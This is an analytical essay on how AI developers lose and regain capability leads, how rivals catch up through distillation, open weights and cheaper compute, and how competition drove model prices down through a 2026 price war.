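OpenAI's position has been steady. Each time it lost the lead, the new leader was less than three points ahead. Anthropic and Google have had weaker periods. When OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, Anthropic's best model was more than eight points behind, and in September 2025 xAI was closer to the lead than either Anthropic or Google. Anthropic and Google both later returned to first place, so a company that falls several months behind can recover.

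A developer near the front can fall behind. Meta's Llama 3.1 was about one point behind the leader in the summer of 2024, ahead of Google's best model, but a year later Meta was 17 points behind. Google was slipping in 2026, when its best model scored about the same as Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Astra then widened Google's gap to about nine points, though these scores predate Google's Gemini 4 models. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months in early 2026.

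No model since GPT-4 has held a lasting capability lead, and GPT-4's lasted only one year. A company can lead for longer than a single model if it keeps releasing new ones, as OpenAI did for six or seven months at a time. The most durable position has been membership of the small group of companies that can take the lead. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been in that group for more than two years, although Google's position looked weaker in 2026. Two years is still much shorter than a ten-year research project, and this record does not show what each company spent to stay in the group.

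## How rivals catch up

A developer can lose much of the value of a new model while the model still leads the index. If a rival sells something nearly as good a few months later, the leader can only charge a smaller premium. Rivals catch up by using published methods, hiring experienced staff, building on open-weight models, training on the leader's outputs, and waiting for the computing cost of a given capability to fall.

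Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers how far such methods can take a company with about a tenth of a frontier developer's computing power. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai), have even less. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as both combined. If a new technique makes everyone's training twice as efficient, the leader's advantage stays at ten to one, so copying narrows the gap only when it helps the follower more than the leader.

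### Published methods and staff

Even when a developer keeps its methods secret, rivals learn something from seeing that an idea works. In 2020 Google DeepMind showed that AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of proteins. A small academic team that knew only the broad design built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. RoseTTAFold scored about 80 per cent on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90 for AlphaFold 2, and Epoch AI estimates that it needed about half as much computing power.

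Leaders can copy followers too, especially those that publish their work. Copying takes time. A company that understood a rival's method on the day of release might still need three months to train a model with it, and the rival would keep improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not eliminated their research costs.

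Some staff have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral AI in France and taken their knowledge with them, but higher pay draws people toward the leading American companies. A junior research scientist earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Epoch AI doubts that copying methods and hiring staff from rivals could together make up for having a tenth as much computing power.

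### Open weights

A company that downloads an open-weight model avoids the cost of pre-training. It can adapt the model to its customers and run it on its own machines, and the original developer can't withdraw it. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match a frontier model's performance within a year, so the company may not need expensive hardware for long.

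Rivals can use open weights to catch up only while companies keep publishing them. Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in July 2024, but Meta later moved towards closed ones. Alibaba publishes most of its models but keeps the best closed, while Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models, citing DeepSeek's example. Since the leading American models are closed, open weights alone can bring a newcomer only up to the level of the best published model.

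### Distillation

Strictly, distillation means training a "student" model on the probabilities that a "teacher" model assigns to each possible next token. A rival that buys access to a closed model usually sees only the text it produces, and most people call training on that text distillation too. The rival sends the teacher many questions, discards the poor answers and trains its own model on the rest.

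Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT* describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University trained a model from Alibaba's Qwen family on answers from OpenAI's o1. They selected about 5,000 answers and used another OpenAI model to translate and process them, which produced 10,750 training examples in two languages.

Developers also distil their own models to make cheaper versions. People comparing GPT-5 with OpenAI's smaller GPT-5 mini preferred the larger model only about 56 per cent of the time. The savings are hard to measure in general. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, though other improvements probably contributed. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the computing needed for broad capabilities several-fold, but less than tenfold.

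A student model tends to do best on tasks like those in its training examples and worse on general knowledge. To reason well in many settings, it probably also needs extensive training by trial and error. Rivals also cannot distil a model that its developer has not released.

### Falling computing needs

The computing power needed for a given capability falls as developers find better methods and data, so a follower needs less just by arriving later. Estimates of how fast it falls differ widely. In 2024, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI used data on pre-training up to 2023 to estimate that the requirement halves about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months is nearly a threefold fall each year. In December 2025, Epoch AI researchers used the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and estimated a faster fall, though one broadly consistent with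 earlier work.

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, got a much higher figure that same month. He looked at the models that reached each level of capability with the least computing power between 2023 and 2025, and included improvements made after pre-training. He estimated that the computing power needed for a given capability fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year, but warned that his quick analysis might contain major mistakes.

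If a developer's new model cost $1 billion in computing to train and chip prices stayed the same, a rival could match it a year later for about $330 million at the threefold rate. At Scher's rates, the rival would need only $63 million or $17 million.

In Epoch AI's own data, the estimated rate at which computing needs fall depends heavily on which models are compared. DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months after the original GPT-4 and scored higher with about a sixth of the training computation. That implies that the computation needed to match a given model falls at least 2.8-fold a year. But DeepSeek's R1 model of May 2025 matched Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three months earlier, with about an eighth of the computation. At that pace, the requirement would fall almost 4,000-fold in a year. The second comparison probably reflects differences between the two companies more than three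 months of progress. Some of the saving may also come from distillation, in which case computing needs are falling partly because developers copy existing models.

### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

DeepSeek, backed by the hedge fund High-Flyer, released V3 in December 2024. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although OpenAI's o1 had already advanced the frontier. DeepSeek published V3's weights and reported an unusually low training cost in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

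The final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for export to China. DeepSeek estimated the cost at $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Pre-training accounted for nearly all of the chip-hours and took less than two months on 2,048 chips. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip-hours on better chips, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025).

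DeepSeek said its $5.6 million figure for training V3 left out earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. The figure covers only chip rental, so it also leaves out salaries. It does not appear to include the cost of an early R1-series model that produced material for V3's last stage of training. A developer that already knew exactly what to do would have to spend $5.6 million to repeat the final run.

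DeepSeek's V3 saved computing power mainly through a "mixture of experts" design. The model has 671 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) but uses only 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic at lower precision. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) checks the reported training time against established scaling formulas, which predict about 2.5 million GPU hours for a model of this kind. DeepSeek's figure is therefore believable and consistent with the known relationship between a model's size, its data and its computing needs.

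In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. OpenAI had introduced such models four months earlier and kept its method secret. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a fairly simple one. DeepSeek began with an experimental model called R1-Zero and trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely:

1. The model writes 16 answers to a question whose answer a program can check, such as a mathematics problem or a coding task.
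2. The program rewards each answer for being correct and for following the required format.
3. Each answer gets an advantage, A = (r − m)/s, where r is its reward, m is the average reward of the group and s is the standard deviation.
4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Because the answers are compared with each other, this takes less computation than earlier methods that trained a second model to judge progress. It also doesn't require people to write out reasoning for the model to imitate.

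R1-Zero's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training, and its answers grew longer as it began to check its own work. But the answers were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek started with a few thousand readable examples and added a reward for keeping to one language. It then trained the model on selected answers and ordinary writing, and finished with more reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek later put the cost of the additional training at $294,000, on top of the cost of V3.

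DeepSeek also published R1's weights, so anyone could download a reasoning model as well as read how to make one. It released smaller models too, distilled from R1 using about 800,000 training examples. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on AIME. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent, one with 7 billion scored 55.5, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9.

On 27 January 2025, a week after R1's release, Nvidia's shares fell about 17 per cent. The company lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company until then. Investors feared that if good models were this cheap to train, developers would buy fewer chips. They soon changed their minds, and by July Nvidia was worth more than $4 trillion.

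R1 showed that a rival could quickly imitate a new kind of model, even though OpenAI had tried to keep the method behind o1 secret. *How far behind are open models?* puts the time from o1-preview to R1 at 4.3 months. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the full delay was probably longer. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much computation as o1, though the figure for o1 is speculative.

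DeepSeek never held first place on the ECI. When Epoch AI compared American and Chinese models around the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April. Frontier development had not become cheap either. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never a lack of money. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) even claim that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, though they think later open models, such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks that brought Anthropic most of its growth.

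### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, or about 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In early 2026 the lag was four months, or 8 points. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14 months. That gap was longest before May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

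Epoch AI measures the lag by taking the best open-weight model on each day and finding the last date on which the frontier was no better. Suppose an open model released on 1 June matches a closed model that led from its release in January until a better one replaced it on 1 March. The lag is three months, because Epoch counts from 1 March, when the frontier passed the open model's level, rather than from the closed model's release in January.

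The 2026 estimate also uses a loose definition of a match. Epoch AI repeatedly recalculated the scores from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open model's central score to be higher, the lag grew from four months to six. For Chinese models, it counted scores within one point as equal. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the different rules probably explain much of the difference between the four-month lag for open models and the seven-month lag for Chinese ones. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, 8 points is also about seven months of progress, so six or seven months is the more realistic figure for general capability.

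The true lag may be longer still. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones. Developers of closed models may also have better models that they haven't released. However, methods that compare when models first reach a given score are biased toward overstating the lag. The first model to reach a score often got a lucky result, and evaluators usually test more closed models, which gives closed models more chances to reach it early.

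All these lags are measured backwards, from a rival model's score to the release of the earlier model it matched. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's index in June 2026, matching a GPT model released 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60, and the 3.4-month lag doesn't show how long an open model would take to reach that score.

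The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, separately measures how far leading open-weight models lag behind the frontier in cyber skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at 4–7 months in mid-2026, compared with 6–10 months through most of 2025. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and on attacks against simulated company networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

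GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. On the long attack, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI regards the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It may also have slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its tests to them. AISI warned that the narrower lag does not show whether open models will soon match the large jump in cyber skill that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

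Other cyber tests also show rivals trailing the leading American models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of AISI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the two institutes later tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together and found it better than GLM-5.2 but still far behind the American leaders. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated the cyber lag at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model.

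### Attempts to slow copying

The simplest defence is to keep the weights private, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their best models. Developers also hide reasoning traces, the working a model produces before its answer, because these make especially good training material. When OpenAI released its first reasoning models, it showed users only a summary of this working and cited competition as one reason. Others limit who can buy access. Anthropic bars customers in some regions and closes accounts it suspects of distillation.

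Public accusations of distillation began soon after DeepSeek released R1. In late January 2025, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later denied that R1 had learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train V3 might have contained text generated by OpenAI's models.

Accusations of distillation became larger and more specific in 2026. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Anthropic granted that frontier developers routinely and legitimately distil their own models, but objected to competitors using the method to acquire capabilities at a fraction of the cost. Epoch AI calculates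 that MiniMax alone could have collected 100 billion tokens, about 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1. This assumes that Anthropic's account is right and that an exchange contained about 10,000 tokens.

In June, Anthropic made a similar accusation against operators linked to Alibaba. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, reports that Alibaba had not answered a request for comment. It quotes Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a common technique and the accusation an attempt to hold China back.

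American officials also accused Chinese firms of distillation, in an advisory that the National Security Agency and other agencies issued on 8 September (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*). *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that on 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation. OpenAI said it had found related activity across more than 15,000 users and traced a core group to people linked to Moonshot. Moonshot had earlier denied developing its models by distillation.

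Outsiders cannot check most of these accusations, because the accusers have not published the account records or server logs. There is better evidence that distillation is common. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which shows distillation spreading from universities into industry. Distillation is not illegal in itself, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their outputs to build competing models. In July, Chinese officials told their American counterparts that distillation was a standard technique and that they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but they made no firm commitment. Chinese industry sources also credit better algorithms and designs for their progress, according to Mediafax.

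### Whether the defences have lengthened the lag

OpenAI hid its models' reasoning traces, but DeepSeek soon released R1, a rival reasoning model. DeepSeek's training method required problems with checkable answers, which a rival can find without access to OpenAI's models. Hiding traces may still slow a company that lacks the computing power or skill to run such training itself.

Anthropic's newer defences seem to have worked on its own service. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* cites early evidence from Anthropic that its safeguards had cut the data collected by distillers by 90 to 99 per cent. Anthropic often banned accounts within two hours of a campaign starting. But the same article repeats a report by The Information, based on anonymous sources, that DeepSeek and Moonshot then turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, where the defences were looser.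 If that is true, one developer's defences mostly moved the copying to a competitor. A company that wants to distil a frontier model needs only one good source, so every leading developer would need strong defences.

The lags show no clear effect from the measures. The rise from three months to four is small compared with how much the lag varies with the choice of rule, and the four-month figure runs only to May 2026, before many of the measures were taken. On 1 September Kimi K3 was about five points behind the leader on the ECI, and after Astra's release it was about nine behind. The average gap earlier in the year was eight. AISI found that the cyber lag was shrinking while Anthropic was closing accounts. Epoch AI's later cyber figure comes from a different test, so it can't show whether the lag has grown since.

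Copying might have been even faster without the defences, and American limits on chip sales to China may also have slowed the followers. A developer can protect a model better by keeping it off general sale, as Anthropic first did with Mythos Preview, but it then gives up most of the sales that would pay for the training.

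## What catching up does to prices

When a rival sells a model about as good as a developer's own, the two can end up in the Bertrand competition that Korinek and Vipra described. Suppose two developers sell equally good models that each cost $2 per million tokens to run. If one charges $5, the other can take its customers by charging $4.90, and the undercutting can continue until the price reaches $2.

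A developer with a better model can charge more than its rival, but only by as much as customers value the difference. Suppose the rival charges $2, the leader's running costs are also $2, and customers would pay $3 extra for the leader's better answers. The leader can charge just under $5 and keep almost $3 after running costs. If the rival improves its model until the difference is worth only 50 cents, the leader can charge at most $2.50 and keep at most 50 cents, even though its own model is as good as before. A developer can also make money without a better model if its running costs are lower. With costs of $1, it could match the rival's $2 price and keep $1.

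Prices don't always fall that far. A developer that undercuts its rivals needs enough chips to serve the customers it attracts, and chips were scarce in 2026. Customers also have to be willing to switch developers.

The first reasoning models show how a premium can disappear and return. Du (2026) reports in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1, while DeepSeek charged $0.55 for R1. In spring 2025 OpenAI could charge $10 for o3, a model R1 could not match. Du argues that o1's high price reflected market power, since DeepSeek could not have sold R1 profitably for so little if reasoning were inherently expensive. But R1 may have been cheaper to run than o1, and DeepSeek may not have made a profit at that price.

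### Three prices that people confuse

The price of a fixed capability is the least a customer must pay for work of a given standard. The list price of the newest model is what its developer charges per million tokens. The cost of a finished task is the price per token times the number of tokens the model uses.

Suppose a developer replaces a $10 model with a better one at the same price, but the new model uses three times as many tokens on each task. A rival then matches the old model for $2. The developer's list price has not changed, the cost of doing a task with its newest model has tripled, and the price of the old capability has fallen by 80 per cent.

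### The price of a fixed capability

PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* cites an estimate from Stanford's AI Index that the price of a model performing at the level of GPT-3.5 fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. Epoch AI found that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. At other performance levels, the drop ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, though the fastest drops were recent and might not last.

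These figures use prices per token, so they miss any change in how many tokens a model needs. Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI included token use in *The Plunging Price of Thought* (2026), which gives the widely quoted price fall of 47 per cent a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, they used five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, with data from 2023 onwards. For each score, they found the cheapest model that could reach it at each date and calculated its cost per question.

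Costs fell by 50 to 52 per cent a quarter in mathematics and by 39 to 43 per cent in games. On average, they fell by 66 per cent a quarter just after a model first reached a given score, and by 32 per cent a quarter two years later. According to the Hindustan Times article *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, Emberson and Roodman suggest that a new capability earns a scarcity premium until competition and better engineering remove it. They did not test this explanation.

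In their most striking example, the price fell much faster than average. In early 2025, a model from OpenAI's o3 family answered about 81 per cent of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test, correctly, at about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents per question. If developers tuned their models to the tests, these figures exaggerate the fall in the cost of useful work. The estimate also applies to customers who always switch to the cheapest adequate model, and few do.

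In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) also looked at the cost of running whole benchmarks, and found that the price of a given level of performance fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year, or 33 to 44 per cent a quarter. This is slower than Emberson and Roodman's estimate, but the gap is small given how much benchmarks and periods can differ.

### List prices and the cost of a task

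List prices of the best models show no such fall. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released three months apart in 2026, both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Du finds no clear trend in flagship prices, but the method makes one hard to find because it counts a model as a flagship only if it costs more than $5 per million input tokens. A developer's best model therefore stops counting as a flagship if the developer cuts its price below $5.

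The cost of a finished task can rise even when the list price per token does not, because reasoning models write many tokens before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues point out that much of the recent progress on benchmarks has required more expensive models. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that this adds a lasting cost to each use. An Epoch AI essay replies that these costs can be large at first but are unlikely to persist, because the price of any given capability falls quickly. Both can be right if customers keep moving to harder tasks, since those who always want the best available answer may never pay less even as each task becomes cheaper.

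### An index that falls more slowly

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, reaches a much lower estimate using a hedonic index, which statisticians also use for computers. Zhu collected 21,024 list prices, estimated each model's capability from its benchmark scores, and fitted this equation:

log(price) = α + β × capability + δ(month)

Here β measures how much more a capable model costs than a weaker one, and δ measures how the price of the same capability changes from month to month. If the average list price stays the same while average capability rises by one standard deviation, a β of 0.56 means that the price of a given capability has fallen by 43 per cent.

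Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token, adjusted for capability, fell by about 40 per cent a year, with a 95 per cent interval of 10 to 59 per cent. The average list price rose slightly, so the whole decline came from the models on sale becoming more capable. Developers rarely cut the price of an existing model, and the prices of individual models fell by only about 7 per cent a year. The adjusted price dropped mainly when cheap new models appeared, such as DeepSeek-R1 in February 2025 and GPT-5 nano that September.

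| Estimate | What it follows | Fall in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Cheapest model at a given score, per token | 9-fold to 900-fold |
| Emberson and Roodman | Cheapest model at a given score, per question | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a benchmark at a given score | 5-fold to 10-fold |
| Zhu | List prices across the market, per token, adjusted for capability | 1.7-fold |

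Zhu's estimate is lower partly because it covers the whole market, whereas Emberson and Roodman follow only the cheapest adequate model. But this doesn't explain the whole gap, because even the lowest price per token in Zhu's data, among models above the median capability of January 2025, fell by only 37 per cent a year. Weighting by use may matter more. For 56 models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for many developers' models, the adjusted price fell at a rate of 86 per cent a year in 2025, or 95 per cent when weighted by use. The weighted rate is close to Emberson and Roodman's 92 per cent, but it comes from one marketplace and a slightly different method.

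Zhu's estimate also depends on the capability scores. It ranged from 29 to 59 per cent a year when Zhu varied the treatment of measurement error and left out six benchmarks that may have been in some models' training data.

Zhu also tried to measure the cost of a finished task but could not tell whether it had risen or fallen. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, and the data covered only 14 of the 87 models that Emberson and Roodman had found to be cheapest at some level. Zhu withdrew a finding on this question that appeared in an earlier version, so the index doesn't contradict the 47 per cent. A developer faces something like Emberson and Roodman's rate if its customers compare every new model, and less pressure if they seldom do.

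### The price war of 2026

The index did not fall between January and July 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic then cut their prices repeatedly. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) describes the sequence of cuts. The table gives some of these prices in dollars per million tokens, with DeepSeek's April price for comparison. A cache read is text that the customer sends again after the model has already processed it, so it costs less to handle.

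| Date in 2026 | Model | Input | Output | Cache read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.0028 |
| 26 June | OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.00 | 30.00 | 0.50 |
| 26 June | OpenAI GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.00 | 6.00 | 0.10 |
| 24 July | Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | 5.00 | 25.00 | 0.50 |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna, after the cut | 0.20 | 1.20 | 0.02 |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol, temporary cut | 4.00 | 20.00 | 0.40 |
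| 22 September | Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 20.00 | 0.20 |
| 22 September | OpenAI GPT-6 Sol | 2.00 | 10.00 | 0.20 |
| 22 September | OpenAI GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 29 September | OpenAI GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.00 | 10.00 | 0.10 |

OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80 per cent on 30 July, five weeks after releasing the model. OpenAI published a chart comparing models by quality and cost per task, and Woolf observes that at its old price Luna would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro. Anthropic made the low introductory price of Claude Sonnet 5 permanent on 10 August, and OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Sol eleven days later.

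On 1 September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 at the same input and output prices as Fable 5 but cut the price of cache reads by 75 per cent. This matters to programmers because a coding agent resends the earlier conversation at every step. Woolf estimates that the cut made the model 70 to 75 per cent cheaper for such work, on the basis that cache reads account for nearly all the spending. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) suggests a smaller saving. In its coding tests, cache reads made up 90 to 94 per cent of the tokens but only 27 to 38 per cent of the cost at Kimi K3's prices. Fable 5's prices are in about the same proportions, so the same work on Fable would have become 20 to 28 per cent cheaper.

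Anthropic and OpenAI both released cheaper models on 22 September. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic said Opus 5.5 costs around 40 per cent less to run than Opus 5 and performs at the level of Fable 5.1. The new prices alone would save 31 to 35 per cent on the coding work just described, and Opus 5.5 also uses fewer tokens. Anthropic said that Sonnet 5.5 and the smaller Haiku 5.5 would follow within weeks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol cost half as much as its discounted predecessor. Woolf found its performance disappointing, but a week later OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, which he found comparable to Astra at a fifth of Astra's input and output prices.

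Other developers were cutting prices too. Mills (2026), in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier*, notes that xAI released Grok 4.7 as a good-value model on 21 September and lost much of its price advantage within 24 hours. Lazarevič, in *AI měla zdražit. Místo toho začíná cenová válka*, reports that Google then priced Gemini 4 Argon at $2 for input and $10 for output, the same as GPT-6.1 Sol. These equal prices are consistent with what the Bertrand account predicts for near-equal sellers, although they may still be well above running costs.

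By the end of September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna was cheaper for input than DeepSeek V4 Flash had been in April, though it still cost almost twice as much for output. Opus 5.5 cost 71 times as much as V4 Flash for output, so Opus makes sense only for work that V4 Flash cannot do well. DeepSeek had by then released V4.1 Flash, which it updated in October. By mid-November, Anthropic and OpenAI had newer flagship models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which Epoch AI was testing on its own work (Epoch AI's *Our latest work*). Some low prices were temporary. Google's offer of $0.75 for input and $3.75 for output on Gemini 3.8 Flash was due to expire at the end of December.

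Chinese developers had fought a similar price war two years earlier. In May 2024 DeepSeek offered its V2 model at $0.14 per million input tokens, and Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance also made large cuts that month. Du finds that token prices worldwide began to fall faster around then. But Du tested many possible dates and reported the one that fitted best, which makes a chance result more likely. OpenAI also released the much cheaper GPT-4o that month, which could also explain the faster decline.

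### Cost savings or rivalry

OpenAI and Anthropic both attributed their September price cuts to greater efficiency. OpenAI cited improvements in caching and inference, and Anthropic called Opus 5.5 its most efficient model. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at Ramp, a company that tracks business spending, told Fortune that the two were in a price war that was making it harder for them to profit.

Better chips explain only part of the long decline in prices. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023, which cuts the cost of the same computation by about a third each year. New chips have also improved more for running AI agents than in raw speed. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Together, these gains would reduce costs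 by less than threefold a year, compared with a 13-fold fall in Emberson and Roodman's prices. The rest must come from more efficient models and software or from smaller margins.

Du attributes almost all the decline in prices to higher productivity, but counts as productivity whatever part of the decline hardware and other measured factors don't explain. Du's data cover prices rather than developers' running costs, so a developer that accepted a lower margin would probably look more productive.

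The timing of the Luna price cut suggests that competition drove it. OpenAI is unlikely to have made the same model five times cheaper to run in five weeks. It probably either had a large margin in June or accepted a very small one in July. Lower costs more easily explain the Opus 5.5 price cut, because Opus 5.5 is a new model and Anthropic said that it needs less computing power.

Rivalry also affects how much of a cost saving reaches buyers. In the earlier example, where buyers take 100 − p units, a monopolist whose unit cost falls from 60 to 10 lowers its price from 80 to 55 and keeps half the saving. Competing sellers would lower their price from 60 to 10, passing on all of it. Efficiency made price cuts possible in 2026, and rivalry probably led developers to pass on more of the savings, and to do so sooner.

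Du offers another sign of growing rivalry, a fall in the Herfindahl-Hirschman index from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026. This index adds up the squares of the sellers' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Du estimates that OpenAI's share fell from 65 to 34 per cent and DeepSeek's rose to 13 per cent. But Du had no sales data and used a substitute for market shares that the paper does not explain. Shares of revenue, tokens and models on offer could give very different results. Du also calls a market highly concentrated only above 2,500, whereas the 2023 American merger guidelines set the threshold at 1,800. Concentration has plausibly fallen, but the figures are too uncertain to rely on.

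Low prices may not last. According to Lazarevič, Michal Bláha, the founder of a Czech transparency group, argues that developers are selling too cheaply to win customers and will raise prices once they have divided up the market. For that to happen, most of the rivals would have to give up first. Lazarevič expects cheap models to remain because so many companies can supply them, although the very best models may become more expensive.

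### How long a model earns money

The 47 per cent estimate gives a rough idea of how quickly a developer must recover its training costs. Suppose a developer has to lower a model's price in line with the price of its capability, while customers keep using the same number of tokens. A fall of 47 per cent a quarter is 19.1 per cent a month, so each month's revenue is 0.809 times the previous month's. If the model earns R in its first month, its lifetime revenue is:

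R + 0.809R + 0.809²R + … = R/(1 − 0.809) ≈ 5.2R

The model therefore earns about 5.2 times its first month's revenue in total, even if it stays on sale indefinitely, with 92 per cent of that coming in the first year. To earn $1 billion, it would need to take in about $191 million in its first month. To keep monthly revenue level, usage would have to grow by about 24 per cent a month (a factor of 1/0.809), or almost 13-fold over a year.

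Lifetime revenue depends heavily on how fast prices fall. If they fall 66 per cent a quarter, the rate for newly reached capabilities, lifetime revenue equals 3.3 months of launch revenue. At 32 per cent a quarter it equals 8.3 months, and at Zhu's rate of 40 per cent a year it equals two years.

This calculation leaves out serving costs, the cost of running the model for customers. If serving costs start at 30 per cent of the launch price and never fall, the price drops below them after six months. By then the developer has earned, after serving costs, only the equivalent of two months of launch revenue towards training. If serving costs fall as fast as the price, it eventually earns the equivalent of 3.7 months.

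The calculation also leaves out the premium a model can earn before rivals match it. A developer that held its launch price for four months before the decline began would collect 9.2 months' worth of launch revenue instead of 5.2. Emberson and Roodman found that costs fall fastest at first, which suggests that few developers can hold their price that long, although some of those early falls may come from a developer's own smaller models.

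Developers usually leave an old model's price almost unchanged, and its revenue falls because customers move to a newer model. If they choose the same developer's next model, the developer keeps them as customers, but first-month revenue has to rise from one model to the next as fast as the cost of training does.

### Whether more use makes up for lower prices

Optimists reply that cheaper models lead people to use so much more AI that they spend more in total, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox. If the price halves, spending rises as long as usage more than doubles. Mills reports that Citadel Securities found overall AI spending rising as prices per token fell. Morgan Stanley expected cheap Chinese models to raise demand for computing by bringing in new customers.

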